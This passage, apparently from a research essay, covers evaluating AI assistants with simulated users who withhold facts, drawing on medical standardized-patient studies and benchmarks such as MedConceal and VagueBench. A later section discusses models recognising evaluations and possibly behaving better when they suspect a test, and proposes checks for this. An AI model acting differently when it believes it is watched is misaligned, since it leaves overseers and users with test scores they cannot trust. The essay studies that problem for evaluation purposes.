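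Models may do better on plain questions of fact. Geathers and colleagues cite a study by Shakur and colleagues in which GPT-4 judged whether students in 2,027 recorded examinations had summarized the patient's history. Its agreement with human graders, corrected for chance, was 0.88. The measures differ too much for a direct comparison, but checking whether an assistant asked about the operation is more like checking whether a student gave a summary than like judging how well the assistant built trust.

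An AI judge's consistency is a poor guide to its accuracy. GPT-4o gave nearly the same scores each time Geathers and colleagues repeated the task (0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but it often disagreed with the experts. In *LLM-Based Data Generation and Clinical Skills Evaluation for Low-Resource French OSCEs* (Huang, Bourgeade and Illina, 2026), a judge's agreement with itself was about 0.9 across repeats of the same prompt, but fell to 0.66 when only the wording changed, from "strictly evaluate" to something more relaxed.

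How strictly items are scored matters particularly for hidden facts. Suppose an item requires the student to ask how often the patient smokes. The student asks only "Do you smoke?" and the patient replies, "I smoke ten cigarettes a day." Under the "soft" standard of Huang and colleagues, the student passes because the information came out. Under their "strict" standard, the student must ask for the information or acknowledge it. The soft standard is enough to record that a fact came out, but neither shows that the assistant elicited it, because even the strict one accepts an acknowledgement.

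Huang and colleagues also report that several models scored about 90% of items correctly. But GPT-4o wrote the conversations from the same lists of items and drafted the reference answers, which people then reviewed. Conversations with real students are messier, so the models would probably score real examinations less accurately.

All these judges score one item at a time, so the results don't show whether a single overall judgement would work better. Scoring by item makes errors easier to find, because the judge can quote, for example, the sentence where the assistant asked about insurance, and a person can check it. The judge should still see the whole conversation, because accuracy fell for every model when Geathers and colleagues had models extract the relevant passages first and then score only those.

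Fajardo and colleagues combine the two approaches in their test of AI doctors. For each of 29 categories, such as medication safety, a model writes an imaginary discussion among experts with opposing views. A model then uses this discussion to score each item in the category. Considering both sides might make the judge more careful, but if the discussion leaves something out, the error may affect every score in the category. The judges were Gemini 2.5 models, and one of the AI doctors they scored was Gemini 2.5 Pro.

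Overall judgements of manner are the riskiest to leave to a model. In one comparison by Han and colleagues, a model judge rated 76% of an AI doctor's messages as at least moderately empathic, compared with 23% of human clinicians' messages. Yet the AI and the clinicians dealt successfully with the patient's main concern equally often, even though the AI had more turns. A tester who relied on the empathy ratings would have ranked the AI far ahead.

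### Whether the player should also score

The person who played the patient is an obvious candidate to score the conversation. Medical schools in the United States use standardized patients as both actors and evaluators, as Peters notes in *The role of standardized patient assessment forms in medical communication skills education*. But *Reliability and validity of OSCE checklists* (Setyonugroho, Kennedy and Kropmans, 2015) reviewed 34 studies of communication checklists for medical students, and examiners alone did the scoring in 24 of them, actors alone in two, and both in eight.

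Having the actor score the conversation saves the cost of an examiner, and the actor knows things that an observer doesn't, such as whether a question felt like an accusation. But actors have to remember the conversation while also playing a part, and they may not notice their own mistakes. If an actor reveals the patient's operation too early and believes that the student asked about it, the student gets an undeserved mark.

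A simulated user has no trouble remembering a short conversation, but shared mistakes are a bigger problem than with a human actor. If the same model plays Dana and judges the assistant, it may interpret a vague question generously both when it reveals the operation and when it awards the mark. Its report of feeling comfortable is just another model judgement, so the main argument for letting the actor score doesn't apply.

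MedConceal has a version of this problem, because the evaluator whose scores decide when a patient reveals a concern also determines the reveal rate. Han and colleagues found that the evaluator agreed well with people (a kappa of 0.75) and that replacing the model behind it didn't change how the systems ranked.

People who test AI assistants should generally keep playing the user separate from scoring the conversation. Software can record which disclosure rule released each fact, and a judge from a different developer can then decide whether the assistant's question met that rule. When people play the users, the tester can ask them one or two questions about how the conversation felt and have someone else complete the checklist.

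### Setting a pass mark

A score of 60% on a hard case may be better work than 80% on an easy one, so a fixed pass mark of 50% makes little sense. Many examiners use borderline regression, which sets a separate mark for each case. It needs both a checklist score and a global rating for every performance:

1. An examiner scores each performance on the checklist.
2. The examiner also gives an overall grade, such as fail, borderline, pass or good.
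3. The tester fits a straight line that predicts the checklist score from the grade.
4. The pass mark is the checklist score that the line predicts for a borderline performance.

For an invented example, suppose experts grade 40 conversations with Dana, and ten receive each grade.

| Grade | Value | Average checklist score |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0 | 20% |
| Borderline | 1 | 45% |
| Pass | 2 | 60% |
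| Good | 3 | 85% |

The line that fits best is

$$\text{checklist score} = 21 + 21 \times \text{grade}$$

so the pass mark is 21 + 21 × 1 = 42%. The tester could simply have used the borderline average of 45%, but that depends on only ten conversations, while the line uses all 40.

Because the method uses every conversation, extreme scores can shift the pass mark. If the ten failing conversations had all scored 0% instead of 20%, the best line would be 7 + 27 × grade, and the pass mark would fall to 34%, even though the borderline conversations had not changed. Cade and Mueller warn about such outliers. They also say the method needs students at every grade and a reasonably close fit, with the grades explaining at least half of the variation in checklist scores. In their own example, with seven stations and 24 chiropractic students, it produced pass marks of about 59% to 68%, compared with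 the traditional 50%.

Someone testing AI assistants will probably have to include both weak and strong ones to get conversations at every grade. The experts who give the grades should know the script but not the checklist scores. If one model judge supplies both the grades and the scores, the line relating them may fit well only because its judgements are consistent with each other. And if the experts prefer a polished letter to a useful warning, the pass mark will reflect that preference.

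If passing depends only on the total score, an assistant can also make up for a serious omission with minor successes. On the long checklist, the assistant that asked ten routine questions would pass whether the pass mark was 42% or any other figure. Testers should therefore fail any conversation, whatever its total, in which the assistant gives Dana a letter that takes effect today without raising the risk to her health coverage.

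## How current assistants perform when users hold things back

Most assistants answer an incomplete request without asking anything. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on VagueBench, using three versions of each of 250 requests. The first version was complete, the "intent-vague" version hid the task, and the "fully vague" version also left out most of the details. A model judge classified each model's first reply as a question or an answer.

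| Model | Asked, intent-vague | Asked, fully vague |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.2% |

These figures leave out a common kind of question, the one that follows an answer. If a reply recommends some restaurants and then asks about other preferences, the judge is told to count it as an answer. Someone who types "Palo Alto Japanese food" is probably well served by three suggestions and a question about budget, so the models may have behaved more sensibly than the table suggests. The strict rule makes more sense for the resignation letter, because a user may copy the letter and never read the question below it. It would be better to count separately the replies that ask first, those that answer and ask,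 and those that only answer.

Zhang and colleagues also had two graduate students look at 100 of the vague requests. The students thought at least 96% of the intent-vague requests and all the fully vague ones called for a question. But they saw the complete request beside each vague one, so they knew what was missing. People who saw only the vague version would probably ask less often, though it's hard to believe they would ask as rarely as the models did.

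### What a prompt changes and what training changes

Zhang and colleagues tried several ways to make Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, ask more questions.

| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Asked, intent-vague | Asked, fully vague | Asked, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompt encouraging questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| Extra computation to plan questions | 58.8% | 62.4% | 56.4% |
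| Training on the best sample conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| DialogGRPO, their full training method | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask questions more often, but it asked equally often about vague and complete requests, 42.8% of the time for each (averaged over the two kinds of vague request). The two trained versions distinguished vague requests from complete ones.

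In DialogGRPO, a stronger model that can see the hidden details proposes several questions at each point in a practice conversation. The simulated user answers each one, and the software scores the question as

$$R = Q + \alpha \min(\Delta, \delta)$$

Here *Δ* is the number of hidden details the answer reveals, *δ* is a cap on how many count, and *α* is a weight. *Q* is the average score of the conversations that could follow, with a deduction for length. The model then learns to favor questions that scored better than the alternatives at the same point in the conversation.

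The trained model's answers also matched more of what users wanted. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match rose from 0.49 to 0.64 for intent-vague requests and from 0.38 to 0.67 for fully vague ones. But it also rose from 0.58 to 0.74 for complete requests, where the model asked almost nothing, so training must have improved the answers in other ways too. Only fully vague requests had a clearly larger gain than complete ones, and asking could explain the difference.

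### Newer models

The leading models in that test have since been replaced. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests newer models as agents that operate a computer for simulated users who leave some requirements unstated. On tasks that involve finding information, where most of the omissions occur, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked one in more than 5% of runs.

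Of 609 questions from all the models, only 24% concerned a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% concerned one the user had already stated and 23% concerned no requirement. On information tasks, agents that asked about an omitted requirement went on to meet it in only 10 of 33 cases (30%), compared with 61% for the same requirements when they worked from the benchmark's original requests. The simulated user may partly explain this, because it limits how much a question can recover.

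The same models ask far more when they play a doctor. *KlinikeBench* (2026) gave 31 models 333 clinical tasks, each with questions that the doctor must ask. Claude Opus 5 covered 89.9% of the required questions, GPT-6 Astra 88.0% and Claude Opus 5.5 84.4%. GPT-4.1, a much older model, covered 89.1%, so models could already ask routine medical questions. Diagnosis has improved more, from 74.2% correct for GPT-4.1 to 87.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.7% for both Claude models. These scores don't show whether a model would follow up a stray remark about a lost job, because a model can cover a fixed list of questions by following a thorough routine.

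### Concerns that patients keep back

MedConceal is a closer test of hidden facts because its simulated patients withhold their concerns until the doctor shows some skill. Han and colleagues compared 159 clinicians with five models on the same 300 cases. The clinicians sent 8.2 messages on average. Each model had one set of conversations with exactly eight messages and another in which it could stop after the fifth message or continue to as many as 20. Afterward, the clinicians and models reported the concerns they had found.

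| Interviewer | Revealed, 8 messages | Revealed, up to 20 | Correctly reported, 8 messages | Correctly reported, up to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 56% | | 41% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52% | 54% | 51% | 56% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 52% | 94% | 8% | 47% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43% | 93% | 11% | 6% |
| Doctor-R1 | 35% | 76% | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 25% | 41% | 44% |

Human interviewers can do better than the clinicians' 56%. Han and colleagues recruited the clinicians online, most had five years of experience or less, and each interview was limited to ten minutes. Native English speakers drew out 69% of the concerns, while the others drew out 50%. If every clinician had worked in their first language, their lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 would probably have been wider.

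GPT-5.2 correctly reported as many concerns as the clinicians did at eight messages, but it elicited the fewest by a wide margin. In 54% of its cases, it correctly named at least one concern although the patient had revealed none, compared with 23% of the clinicians' cases. Its ranking therefore depends on whether correct guesses count.

Guessing works best for common worries. Han and colleagues chose cases with common medical conditions, which may also make the patients' worries easier to guess. Guessing would work less well for an unusual obstacle, such as living on a remote island. A doctor who acts on an unconfirmed guess may also address a problem the patient doesn't have.

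GPT-5.2 may not have been guessing, though. The model judge was supposed to accept a reported concern only if something the patient had said supported it. If the judge followed this rule, patients gave clues that the software didn't count as revealing the concern. GPT-5.2 should then get credit for noticing those clues, though not for following them up. Reading some of those conversations would show whether it was guessing.

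### Whether the simulated patient gives in

Small models that got up to 20 messages had the two highest reveal rates, 94% and 93%. The number of messages partly explains this, because a concern stays revealed once it has come out, so a doctor needs to succeed only once. At the benchmark's settings, a single message that scores about 0.57 or more releases a concern, whatever came before it. A model with a 10% chance of sending such a message each time would release a given concern in 57% of eight-message conversations and 88% of 20-message ones, without getting any better at asking.

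In MedConceal's second task, the doctor has to address the patient's main concern and persuade the patient to accept a plan. The same two small models again had up to 20 messages, but Qwen-3.5-9B brought out the concern in only 7% of cases and OpenBioLLM-8B in 4%. The patient seems to give in to repeated questions but not to repeated advice. The cooperative simulated customer that Deng and colleagues used had a similar weakness.

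Real patients may also open up if a doctor keeps asking, so this behavior isn't necessarily a flaw. But Han and colleagues had no human standardized patients with whom to compare the pace of disclosure, and fewer than a fifth of their clinicians continued past 12 messages. The 94% is therefore poor evidence that a small model questions patients better than a doctor does. A fairer comparison is between the clinicians and the models' results at eight messages.

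Qwen-3.5-9B also correctly reported surprisingly little of what patients revealed in the longer conversations. Its messages had grown from 25 words to 73 on average, so it may have lost track of what patients had said. Alternatively, the software may have marked concerns as revealed when patients had only hinted at them, but this seems less likely because OpenBioLLM-8B correctly reported 47% of what the same simulated patients revealed to it. Han and colleagues could check which explanation is right by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write up Qwen's conversations, as it did for the clinicians'.

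### Acting on what the patient reveals

Clinicians also led in the second task at eight messages. The last column below is the second divided by the first.

| Interviewer | Main concern revealed | Main concern addressed | Addressed, if revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 49% | 43% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8 messages | 31% | 29% | 94% |
| Doctor-R1, 8 messages | 35% | 15% | 43% |
| Doctor-R1, up to 20 messages | 44% | 43% | 98% |
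| GPT-5.2, 8 messages | 9% | 8% | 89% |

The clinicians did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 because they got more patients to reveal the concern. Once patients revealed it, Claude addressed it at least as often as the clinicians did. Doctor-R1 did badly when limited to eight messages, probably because it ran out of messages. Addressing a concern typically took three more messages after the patient revealed it, and with up to 20 messages Doctor-R1 caught up with the clinicians.

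This differs from the experiments by Weiner and colleagues, where doctors often learned that a patient couldn't afford his inhaler and still got the plan wrong. But MedConceal sets an easier standard for acting on the answer. The software counts a concern as addressed when enough consecutive messages from the doctor score well on qualities such as explaining the treatment and responding to the worry. A doctor could pass while recommending something the patient can't afford. The standard can also be too strict, because each case has only one target plan. Sending a patient who is short of money to urgent care instead of an emergency department may be sensible and still fail.

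Doctor-R1, allowed up to 20 messages, and the clinicians each succeeded in 128 of the 300 cases, but both succeeded in only 63 of the same cases. In the 65 cases where only the clinician succeeded, less than 1% of Doctor-R1's messages probed for a concern, and 89% reassured the patient or gave instructions. One of these cases was the knee injury on the remote island. The clinician asked about cost and travel and suggested a remote consultation. Doctor-R1 recommended an orthopedic examination from the start and never learned that the patient couldn't easily get to one.

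In the 65 cases where only Doctor-R1 succeeded, it probed in 13% of its messages and the clinicians in 6% of theirs. Both did better in cases where they probed more, although easier patients may also have prompted more probing.

### Examinations with human actors

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) is the human-actor study that comes closest to testing hidden facts. It compared two versions of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, on 60 cases. Only one version had practiced interviews with simulated patients. Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients and decided message by message whether the model had earned an answer about a guarded fact, such as how an earlier treatment had gone. Fifteen other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which version had conducted the interview.

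The trained version scored higher in 46 of the 60 cases. It averaged 3.04 out of 5 for clinical skills, compared with 2.32 for the untrained version, and the largest gains were in taking the patient's history. Its interviews were also much longer, with a median of 60 messages to the untrained version's eight, although both had the same detailed instructions to take a structured history. An interview that long could exhaust a real patient. The psychiatrists who played the patients rated the two versions similarly on a questionnaire about the consultation (3.01 and 2.79 out of 5), and the difference could be due to chance.

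The main score combines 22 ratings of the interview and diagnosis, so it doesn't directly measure how many guarded facts came out. Two automated tests with simulated patients measure this more directly. The trained version left out at least one critical question in 60.6% of 127 ordinary cases, compared with 96.9% for the untrained version. In another 256 cases designed to cause unsafe behavior, some patients hid a crisis behind a harmless complaint. The trained version failed to recommend sufficiently urgent care in 12.9% of these cases, and the untrained version in 30.5%. The study had no comparison group of human clinicians, so it can't show whether either version is as good as a psychiatrist.

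Schmidgall and colleagues also show that a model can look better with simulated patients than with psychiatrists playing the patients. They used one model judge to score the same 60 cases in both settings. The average gain from training was 0.21 with psychiatrists and 0.34 with simulated patients, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the trained version's median interview fell from 60 messages to 16. The two settings used different chat interfaces, which may explain part of this. The gains on individual cases in the simulation had almost no relation to those in the psychiatrists' own ratings (a correlation of 0.09), so the simulation was a poor guide to which cases training helped.

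*Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (Saab, Freyberg and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's other medical interviewer, AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), with primary care doctors. In text chats, 25 actors presented 105 cases to AMIE and to the doctors. Specialists rated AMIE higher on 29 of 32 general measures and on seven of nine concerning images and documents. The actors uploaded a photograph of a rash, a heart tracing or a medical document only if asked. This tests whether AMIE asks for missing information, but not whether it can draw out what patients are reluctant to share, since most would happily send a photograph.

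Software around AMIE's language model also helps determine when it asks questions. The software keeps a list of gaps in the patient's story, and a separate step checks whether the system has enough information to move on to a diagnosis. AMIE's good results therefore don't show that the language model alone would keep asking questions.

Later AMIE examinations changed the comparison group or the medium. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) added nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who worked under the same restrictions as AMIE. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) compared AMIE by text, AMIE by video and doctors by video on 100 cases with visible or audible clues. Such cases could test whether a system notices distress that the actor never mentions. AMIE has also interviewed real patients, in *A prospective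 clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). But a high overall score for a consultation doesn't show that AMIE can uncover something a patient is reluctant to say.

### Habit or lack of ability

Zhang and colleagues think assistants rarely ask questions because of how developers train them. Much of this training uses single replies and rewards direct answers, so a model has little chance to learn that a question can help later. Their results give this explanation some support. Larger models didn't consistently ask more than small ones, and a prompt alone raised Qwen3.5-27B from about 2% to about 43%. The high scores on *KlinikeBench* also fit this explanation, because models that rarely ask ordinary users questions ask most of the required ones when they play a doctor.

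But models that start asking questions may ask them at the wrong time or about the wrong things. The prompted Qwen questioned complete requests as often as vague ones, and most of the questions in *PersonaCUABench* missed what the user had left out. Sikes and Sreedharan gave models planning puzzles in which a person had goals that weren't in the instructions. None of the models asked about those goals without being required to, but this is weak evidence that models don't ask on their own, because the prompt told them to name the goals. When a second experiment required the models to ask questions first, the share of puzzles in which Gemma-4-26B found every goal rose from 13% to 42% for block stacking, while Qwen3.5-27B's share fell from 52% to 37% for planetary rovers.

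Qwen also became more likely to add goals the person didn't have, with the average share of such answers across the puzzles rising from 11% to 36%. Some of this may have happened because the model playing the person occasionally gave wrong information. That model also sometimes listed the goals outright, so even Gemma's improvement isn't clear evidence of good questioning.

The training results suggest that assistants fail to ask out of habit rather than lack of skill, but they don't settle the question. Zhang and colleagues used fewer than 5,000 requests, adjusted only a small add-on to the model, and found no loss of general ability. Even Llama-3.1-8B went from asking about 1% of the time to 77% on intent-vague requests and 82% on fully vague ones. However, the stronger model that proposed the practice questions had access to the hidden details, so training on the best of those questions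 could teach a new skill as well as undo a habit.

The improvement also carried over only partly to other tasks. On AmbigQA (a set of factual questions, many with more than one possible answer), the trained Qwen asked for clarification on 16% of the ambiguous questions, up from 1%, and a trained Gemma3-27B did so on 34%. Training doesn't always remove the tendency to stop early. The assistants that M R and colleagues trained to clarify image requests usually asked at least one question but stopped before using all the questions they were allowed.

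Assistants probably ask so rarely mainly out of habit. Knowing when to ask seems to be a separate skill, which models mostly lack at first but can learn with little training, at least for requests that are visibly incomplete. A developer who only adds "ask questions when needed" to a prompt may therefore get an assistant that questions every user, even when it doesn't need to.

This kind of training could even make things worse for the user with the visa. After training, Zhang and colleagues' model answered about 95% of complete requests immediately, and this user's request looks complete.

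## Whether the assistant knows it is being tested

An assistant that questions Dana carefully in a test might write her letter immediately if it thought she was a real user. Medical researchers distinguish between competence, what a doctor can do, and performance, what the doctor does on an ordinary day. An announced examination measures competence, but measuring performance requires an unannounced visit, in which the doctor isn't told that the patient is an actor.

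### The same cases, announced and unannounced

In *Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (1991), Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues tested 34 Dutch doctors twice. Actors playing patients with a headache, diarrhea, shoulder pain or diabetes first visited the doctors' practices unannounced. Five months later, the doctors saw the same four cases at the medical school, played by different actors. This time the doctors knew they were being tested, and the researchers told them to do their best and take as long as they liked.

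| Average total for the four cases | Unannounced visits | Announced examination |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary actions (of 68) | 37.1 | 49.1 |
| Optional actions (of 29) | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Superfluous actions | 9.1 | 20.3 |
| Minutes | 38.7 | 55.6 |

The doctors did about 27 more things in the examination, of which only 12 were necessary and 11 were superfluous. An assistant that suspects a test might similarly ask more questions of every kind. The doctors also had more time in the examination, so knowing about the test explains only part of the gap. An assistant has no other patients waiting, so its gap could be smaller.

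How much doctors did in the examination was almost uncorrelated with how much they did in their practices (−0.04). With so few doctors, the true correlation could still be as high as about 0.3, and results from four consultations depend heavily on chance. A score that combined efficiency with speed correlated at 0.45 between the two settings, but consultation length alone correlated at 0.49, so the combined score's correlation may reflect little more than that doctors who were quick in the examination were also quick in their practices.

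*Comparing Announced with Unannounced Standardized Patients for Assessing Diagnostic Error* (Schwartz, Weiner and Binns-Calvey, 2011) compared the 111 internists who had received unannounced visits with 59 fourth-year medical students who saw the same cases in an announced test. The internists' odds of probing a contextual clue were about a third lower than the students', and their odds of probing a biomedical clue or planning appropriate care were less than half the students'. If internists are at least as able and motivated as students, the unannounced visits must have been harder. But the research on checklists showed that experienced doctors also skip routine questions in announced interviews, so part of the difference may come from habit.

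Announcing a test doesn't give examinees knowledge they lack. In *Irrational Use of Medicine in the Treatment of Presumptive Asthma*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) gave 370 village clinicians in southwestern China an announced test on an asthma case and sent actors with the same case to 104 of them. Only 10% prescribed the correct medicines in the test, compared with 12% in the visits. But 55% prescribed five or more drugs in the test, while nobody did in the visits, partly because the actors refused injections.

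### How to send an actor without being noticed

Researchers usually ask doctors for consent long before the visit. In January 1988, Rethans and colleagues asked 442 doctors to accept visits from actors posing as patients at some point in the next three years, and 137 agreed. The researchers didn't say when the actors would come or what they would complain of, but promised to reveal afterward which patients had been actors. The actors registered with the practices four months ahead, and the visits began at least a year after the doctors agreed. Volunteers may be better doctors than those who refuse, so the true gap between competence and performance could be larger or smaller.

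In Schwartz and colleagues' New Jersey study of feedback to primary care providers, a staff member at each practice knew about the actors. This person helped book the visits, made sure the actors were seen although they had no insurance, and later removed the visits from billing and quality reports. The actors secretly recorded the conversations. After getting the doctor's notes, the researchers emailed the doctor to say that the patient had been an actor and to ask whether the doctor had suspected it.

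Most actors pose as new patients, because a returning patient needs a history with the practice. In *Fielding incognito standardised patients as 'known' patients in a controlled trial* (2004), Maiburg, Rethans and colleagues put the actors' real personal details and invented medical histories into the files of 50 practices. They also taught the actors what each practice looked like inside, since a returning patient would know.

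### How often doctors notice

Early researchers reported that doctors rarely detected the actors posing as patients. A 1994 review by Vu and Barrows put the detection rate at 2% to 4% in studies where doctors noticed any actors. Rethans and colleagues arranged 156 visits, and the doctors detected none of the actors.

Later studies often found higher detection rates. Trainees recognized the actor in 74 of the 287 visits that Maiburg and colleagues ran (26%), mainly because of flaws in the invented records or in the acting. In *Family Medicine Residents' Performance with Detected Versus Undetected Simulated Patients* (2004), Kahan, Liu and colleagues sent actors posing as problem drinkers to 56 residents, who detected them in 45 of 104 visits (43%). Some actors "did not act like a drinker", and some were of a different social class from the clinic's usual patients. In New Jersey, doctors said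 they had suspected an actor in 19 visits, which is 9% of all 217 visits but 21% of the 92 for which the doctor answered the email.

These rates are hard to compare, because a doctor who has to telephone a researcher to report a suspicion will do so less often than one who only has to answer a question. Of the 128 articles in *A systematic review of the use of unannounced standardized patients* (2025), 48 gave no information about detection.

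Researchers often exclude visits in which the actor was detected. In *Use of Simulated Patients to Evaluate Combined Oral Contraceptive Dispensing Practices*, pharmacists who suspected that a patient was an actor telephoned the researchers with the date and time of the visit and the drug they had dispensed. The researchers excluded the visit if the pharmacist was right.

Whether dropping these visits makes the results more accurate depends on why detected visits differ. Kahan and colleagues found that residents scored substantially higher when they had detected the actor, even compared with the same resident's undetected visit. Residents may have tried harder once they realized they were being tested. But a resident who takes a careful history also has more chances to notice that the patient doesn't act like a drinker, so dropping detected visits could remove some of the best interviews.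 In New Jersey, there was no clear relation between suspicion and performance, but 19 suspected visits are too few to rule one out.

### Callers and online patients

An actor who visits a clinic has to look and move like a patient. On the telephone or in a text chat, only the words matter, as with most users of an AI assistant.

Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008), in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, had actors make 357 calls to 17 Dutch centers that give medical advice in the evening. Six of the seven cases formed pairs that differed in the answer to a single question. In one pair, a parent says that a five-year-old has just vomited and asks whether to give him paracetamol. In the serious version, the boy had a fall that afternoon, but the parent remembers it only if the call handler asks about head injuries. Like the visa, the fall stays hidden because the parent hasn't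 connected it with the request.

| Problem | Hidden fact in the serious version | Right advice, harmless version | Right advice, serious version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vomiting child | A fall, with a swelling on the head | 96% | 2% |
| Nosebleed | Several new bruises | 96% | 2% |
| Fever | Irregular use of malaria tablets | 94% | 22% |

The call handlers asked only 21% of the required questions and told nearly everyone to stay at home, which was right for the harmless versions. In 153 calls they should have told the actor to come in that evening, and they did so in 17. Derkx and colleagues could find no clinical reason for the advice in seven of those 17 calls, so even some of the good advice may have been luck.

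None of the centers reported detecting a call. But the researchers asked by letter after a year of calls, and whoever answered may not have known that a colleague had suspected one. The Chinese study of online doctors used an even weaker check. Song and colleagues counted the detection rate as zero because no doctor voiced suspicion in the chat, but a doctor could have suspected an actor and carried on without saying so.

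The Chinese study is nevertheless the closest precedent for testing a deployed assistant. A tester can open an ordinary account, send Dana's message and save the conversation. This tests the product that people use, including any standing instructions from the developer, memory of earlier chats and web search. A model reached through a programming interface may behave differently.

### What could give Dana away

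A simulated user who writes in complete, tidy sentences may not sound like someone in a hurry. "Before they do it for me" is a fairly natural clue, but a request for two paragraphs that mentions a lost job, a bad back and a letter from an insurer might look like a test. Real users may also lose patience sooner than a simulated one who answers every question politely.

Invented facts can also reveal the test, as the invented records did in the Dutch practices. An assistant with web search could look up Harlow Furniture and find no such company. It may also recognize published cases from its training data, so testers can keep some cases private and replace them regularly.

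Models do consider that they might be in a test. When the British government tested whether a pre-release version of one model behaved as intended, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an evaluation. The rate is probably lower when a user asks for a resignation letter, because that is a more ordinary situation.

### Whether suspicion makes an assistant ask more

The 96% figure doesn't measure how many questions the model would ask Dana. The model's reasoning might include "this may be a test" and it might write the letter anyway. The studies of doctors can't answer this question either, because their results conflict and an assistant's reasons for not asking are different.

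Researchers could test whether an assistant asks more or less often when told it is being evaluated by adding a sentence to half of the conversations, chosen at random, saying that they are part of an evaluation. The sentence shouldn't mention questions or hidden facts, because that would also prompt the assistant to ask. With 200 conversations in each half and an assistant that asks in about 20% of them, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 percentage points. This would be a better test than comparing conversations in which the assistant voices suspicion with those in which it doesn't, which has the same problem as the study by Kahan and colleagues, since a glaring clue could make the assistant both suspicious and curious.

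If telling the assistant that it is being tested doesn't make it ask questions more often, unspoken suspicion is unlikely to matter much. If it asks far more often when told, a high score could come from an assistant that recognized the test.

Low scores are easier to trust than high ones. Most models in VagueBench asked a question in response to fewer than one in twenty incomplete requests, and if suspecting a test makes them ask more, they ask real users even less often. The scores of nearly 90% that models achieved when playing a doctor are more doubtful, because an obvious medical case with a patient waiting to be questioned looks a lot like a test.

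### A suspicion check for assistants

A tester can adapt the doctors' email:

1. **Save and score the conversation first.** A question asked afterward can't change what the assistant has already done.
2. **Ask in a separate copy.** The question could be "Some of these users are following a script. How likely is it that this one was?" The tester should make sure that the assistant doesn't remember it in later conversations.
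3. **Ask the same about real conversations.** These should be similar requests from people who have agreed to this use.
4. **Search any written reasoning for suspicion.** This catches doubts that arose before anyone asked, but not those the assistant never wrote down.
5. **Report scores with and without the suspected conversations.**

The third step matters because asking whether a conversation is a test implies that something is wrong. Suppose an assistant calls 45 of 100 scripted conversations likely tests. If it also calls 40 of 100 real ones likely tests, it can barely tell them apart. If it calls only 5 real ones likely tests, the script needs work, and the assistant's reasons may show which parts to fix. The New Jersey researchers had no such comparison, and they told doctors the truth before asking, which could have led some to falsely remember being suspicious.

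The fifth step avoids guessing whether suspicion of a test made the assistant ask. In an invented example, half of 100 conversations contain a glaring clue and half a faint one. The assistant follows up on 30 of the glaring clues and 10 of the faint ones, and it suspects a test whenever the clue is glaring. It scores 40% across all the conversations and 20% when the ones it suspected are excluded. If real users drop glaring clues just as often and suspicion had no effect, 40% is the better estimate. If the assistant followed up on the glaring clues only because it suspected a test, 40% is too high.

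### The ethics of not saying so

Secret testing has a good justification in medicine. Collins, Moles and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical considerations for mystery shopper studies of pharmaceutical sales*, point out that records can be incomplete, people misreport what they did, and observation can change behavior. Clinicians may still resent being tested secretly. Alinier and Oriot (2022), in *Simulation-based education*, write that people can feel deceived if they haven't consented immediately beforehand, as when an actor visits unannounced, and that a discussion afterward can restore trust.

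According to Oxford University Press (2016), the American Medical Association's ethics committee recommended endorsing "secret shopper" patients, but the association set the recommendation aside. The article, by someone who works with such patients, proposes treating the results like peer review, so that nobody can use them to discipline doctors or cut their pay.

Some researchers don't ask clinicians for consent. For *Variations in the quality of tuberculosis care in urban India*, two ethics committees waived consent for clinicians in Mumbai and Patna. Clinicians there gathered at association meetings, so they would have been more likely to detect the standardized patients if they had known about the study, and the committees judged the risk to clinicians minimal. As a compromise, a dental assistant in *Exploring the usability of simulated patient methodology in dental clinics* suggested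 telling the manager or owner but not the rest of the staff.

Using actors can also leave less care for real patients. In a 2015 letter from the House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, a subcommittee chairman complained that actors in Weiner's research had used real appointments and laboratory tests while veterans faced long waits. The letter also describes complaints about a later phase, in which real veterans carried recorders. Staff had allegedly asked one veteran at least four times to take part, and some participants slipped the doctor a handwritten note about the recording, which defeated the purpose of recording in secret.

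Most of this matters less for an assistant. It has no job or reputation to lose, and a few hundred extra chats don't delay other users. It is an open question whether a model has interests that deception could harm, but a made-up request for a letter would be a very mild deception. There is also little reason to keep the results confidential, as one might for a doctor, because users benefit from knowing which assistants ask about missing information.

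The concern about scarce resources also applies when an assistant can involve other people. A scripted user who seems suicidal might trigger a review by the company's staff, and an assistant that books appointments could take one from a real patient. Testers should run such cases in a copy of the product that can't contact anyone, or arrange them with the developer. Like the dental clinic's manager, someone at the company can know that tests will happen without knowing which accounts or cases the testers will use.

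Frequent secret tests could harm real users. If an assistant learns in training that troubling stories from users are often scripted, it may take a real person's danger less seriously. Developers should keep test conversations out of training data and check that an assistant that suspects a test still responds as if the user were real.

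## Whether scores carry over to real users

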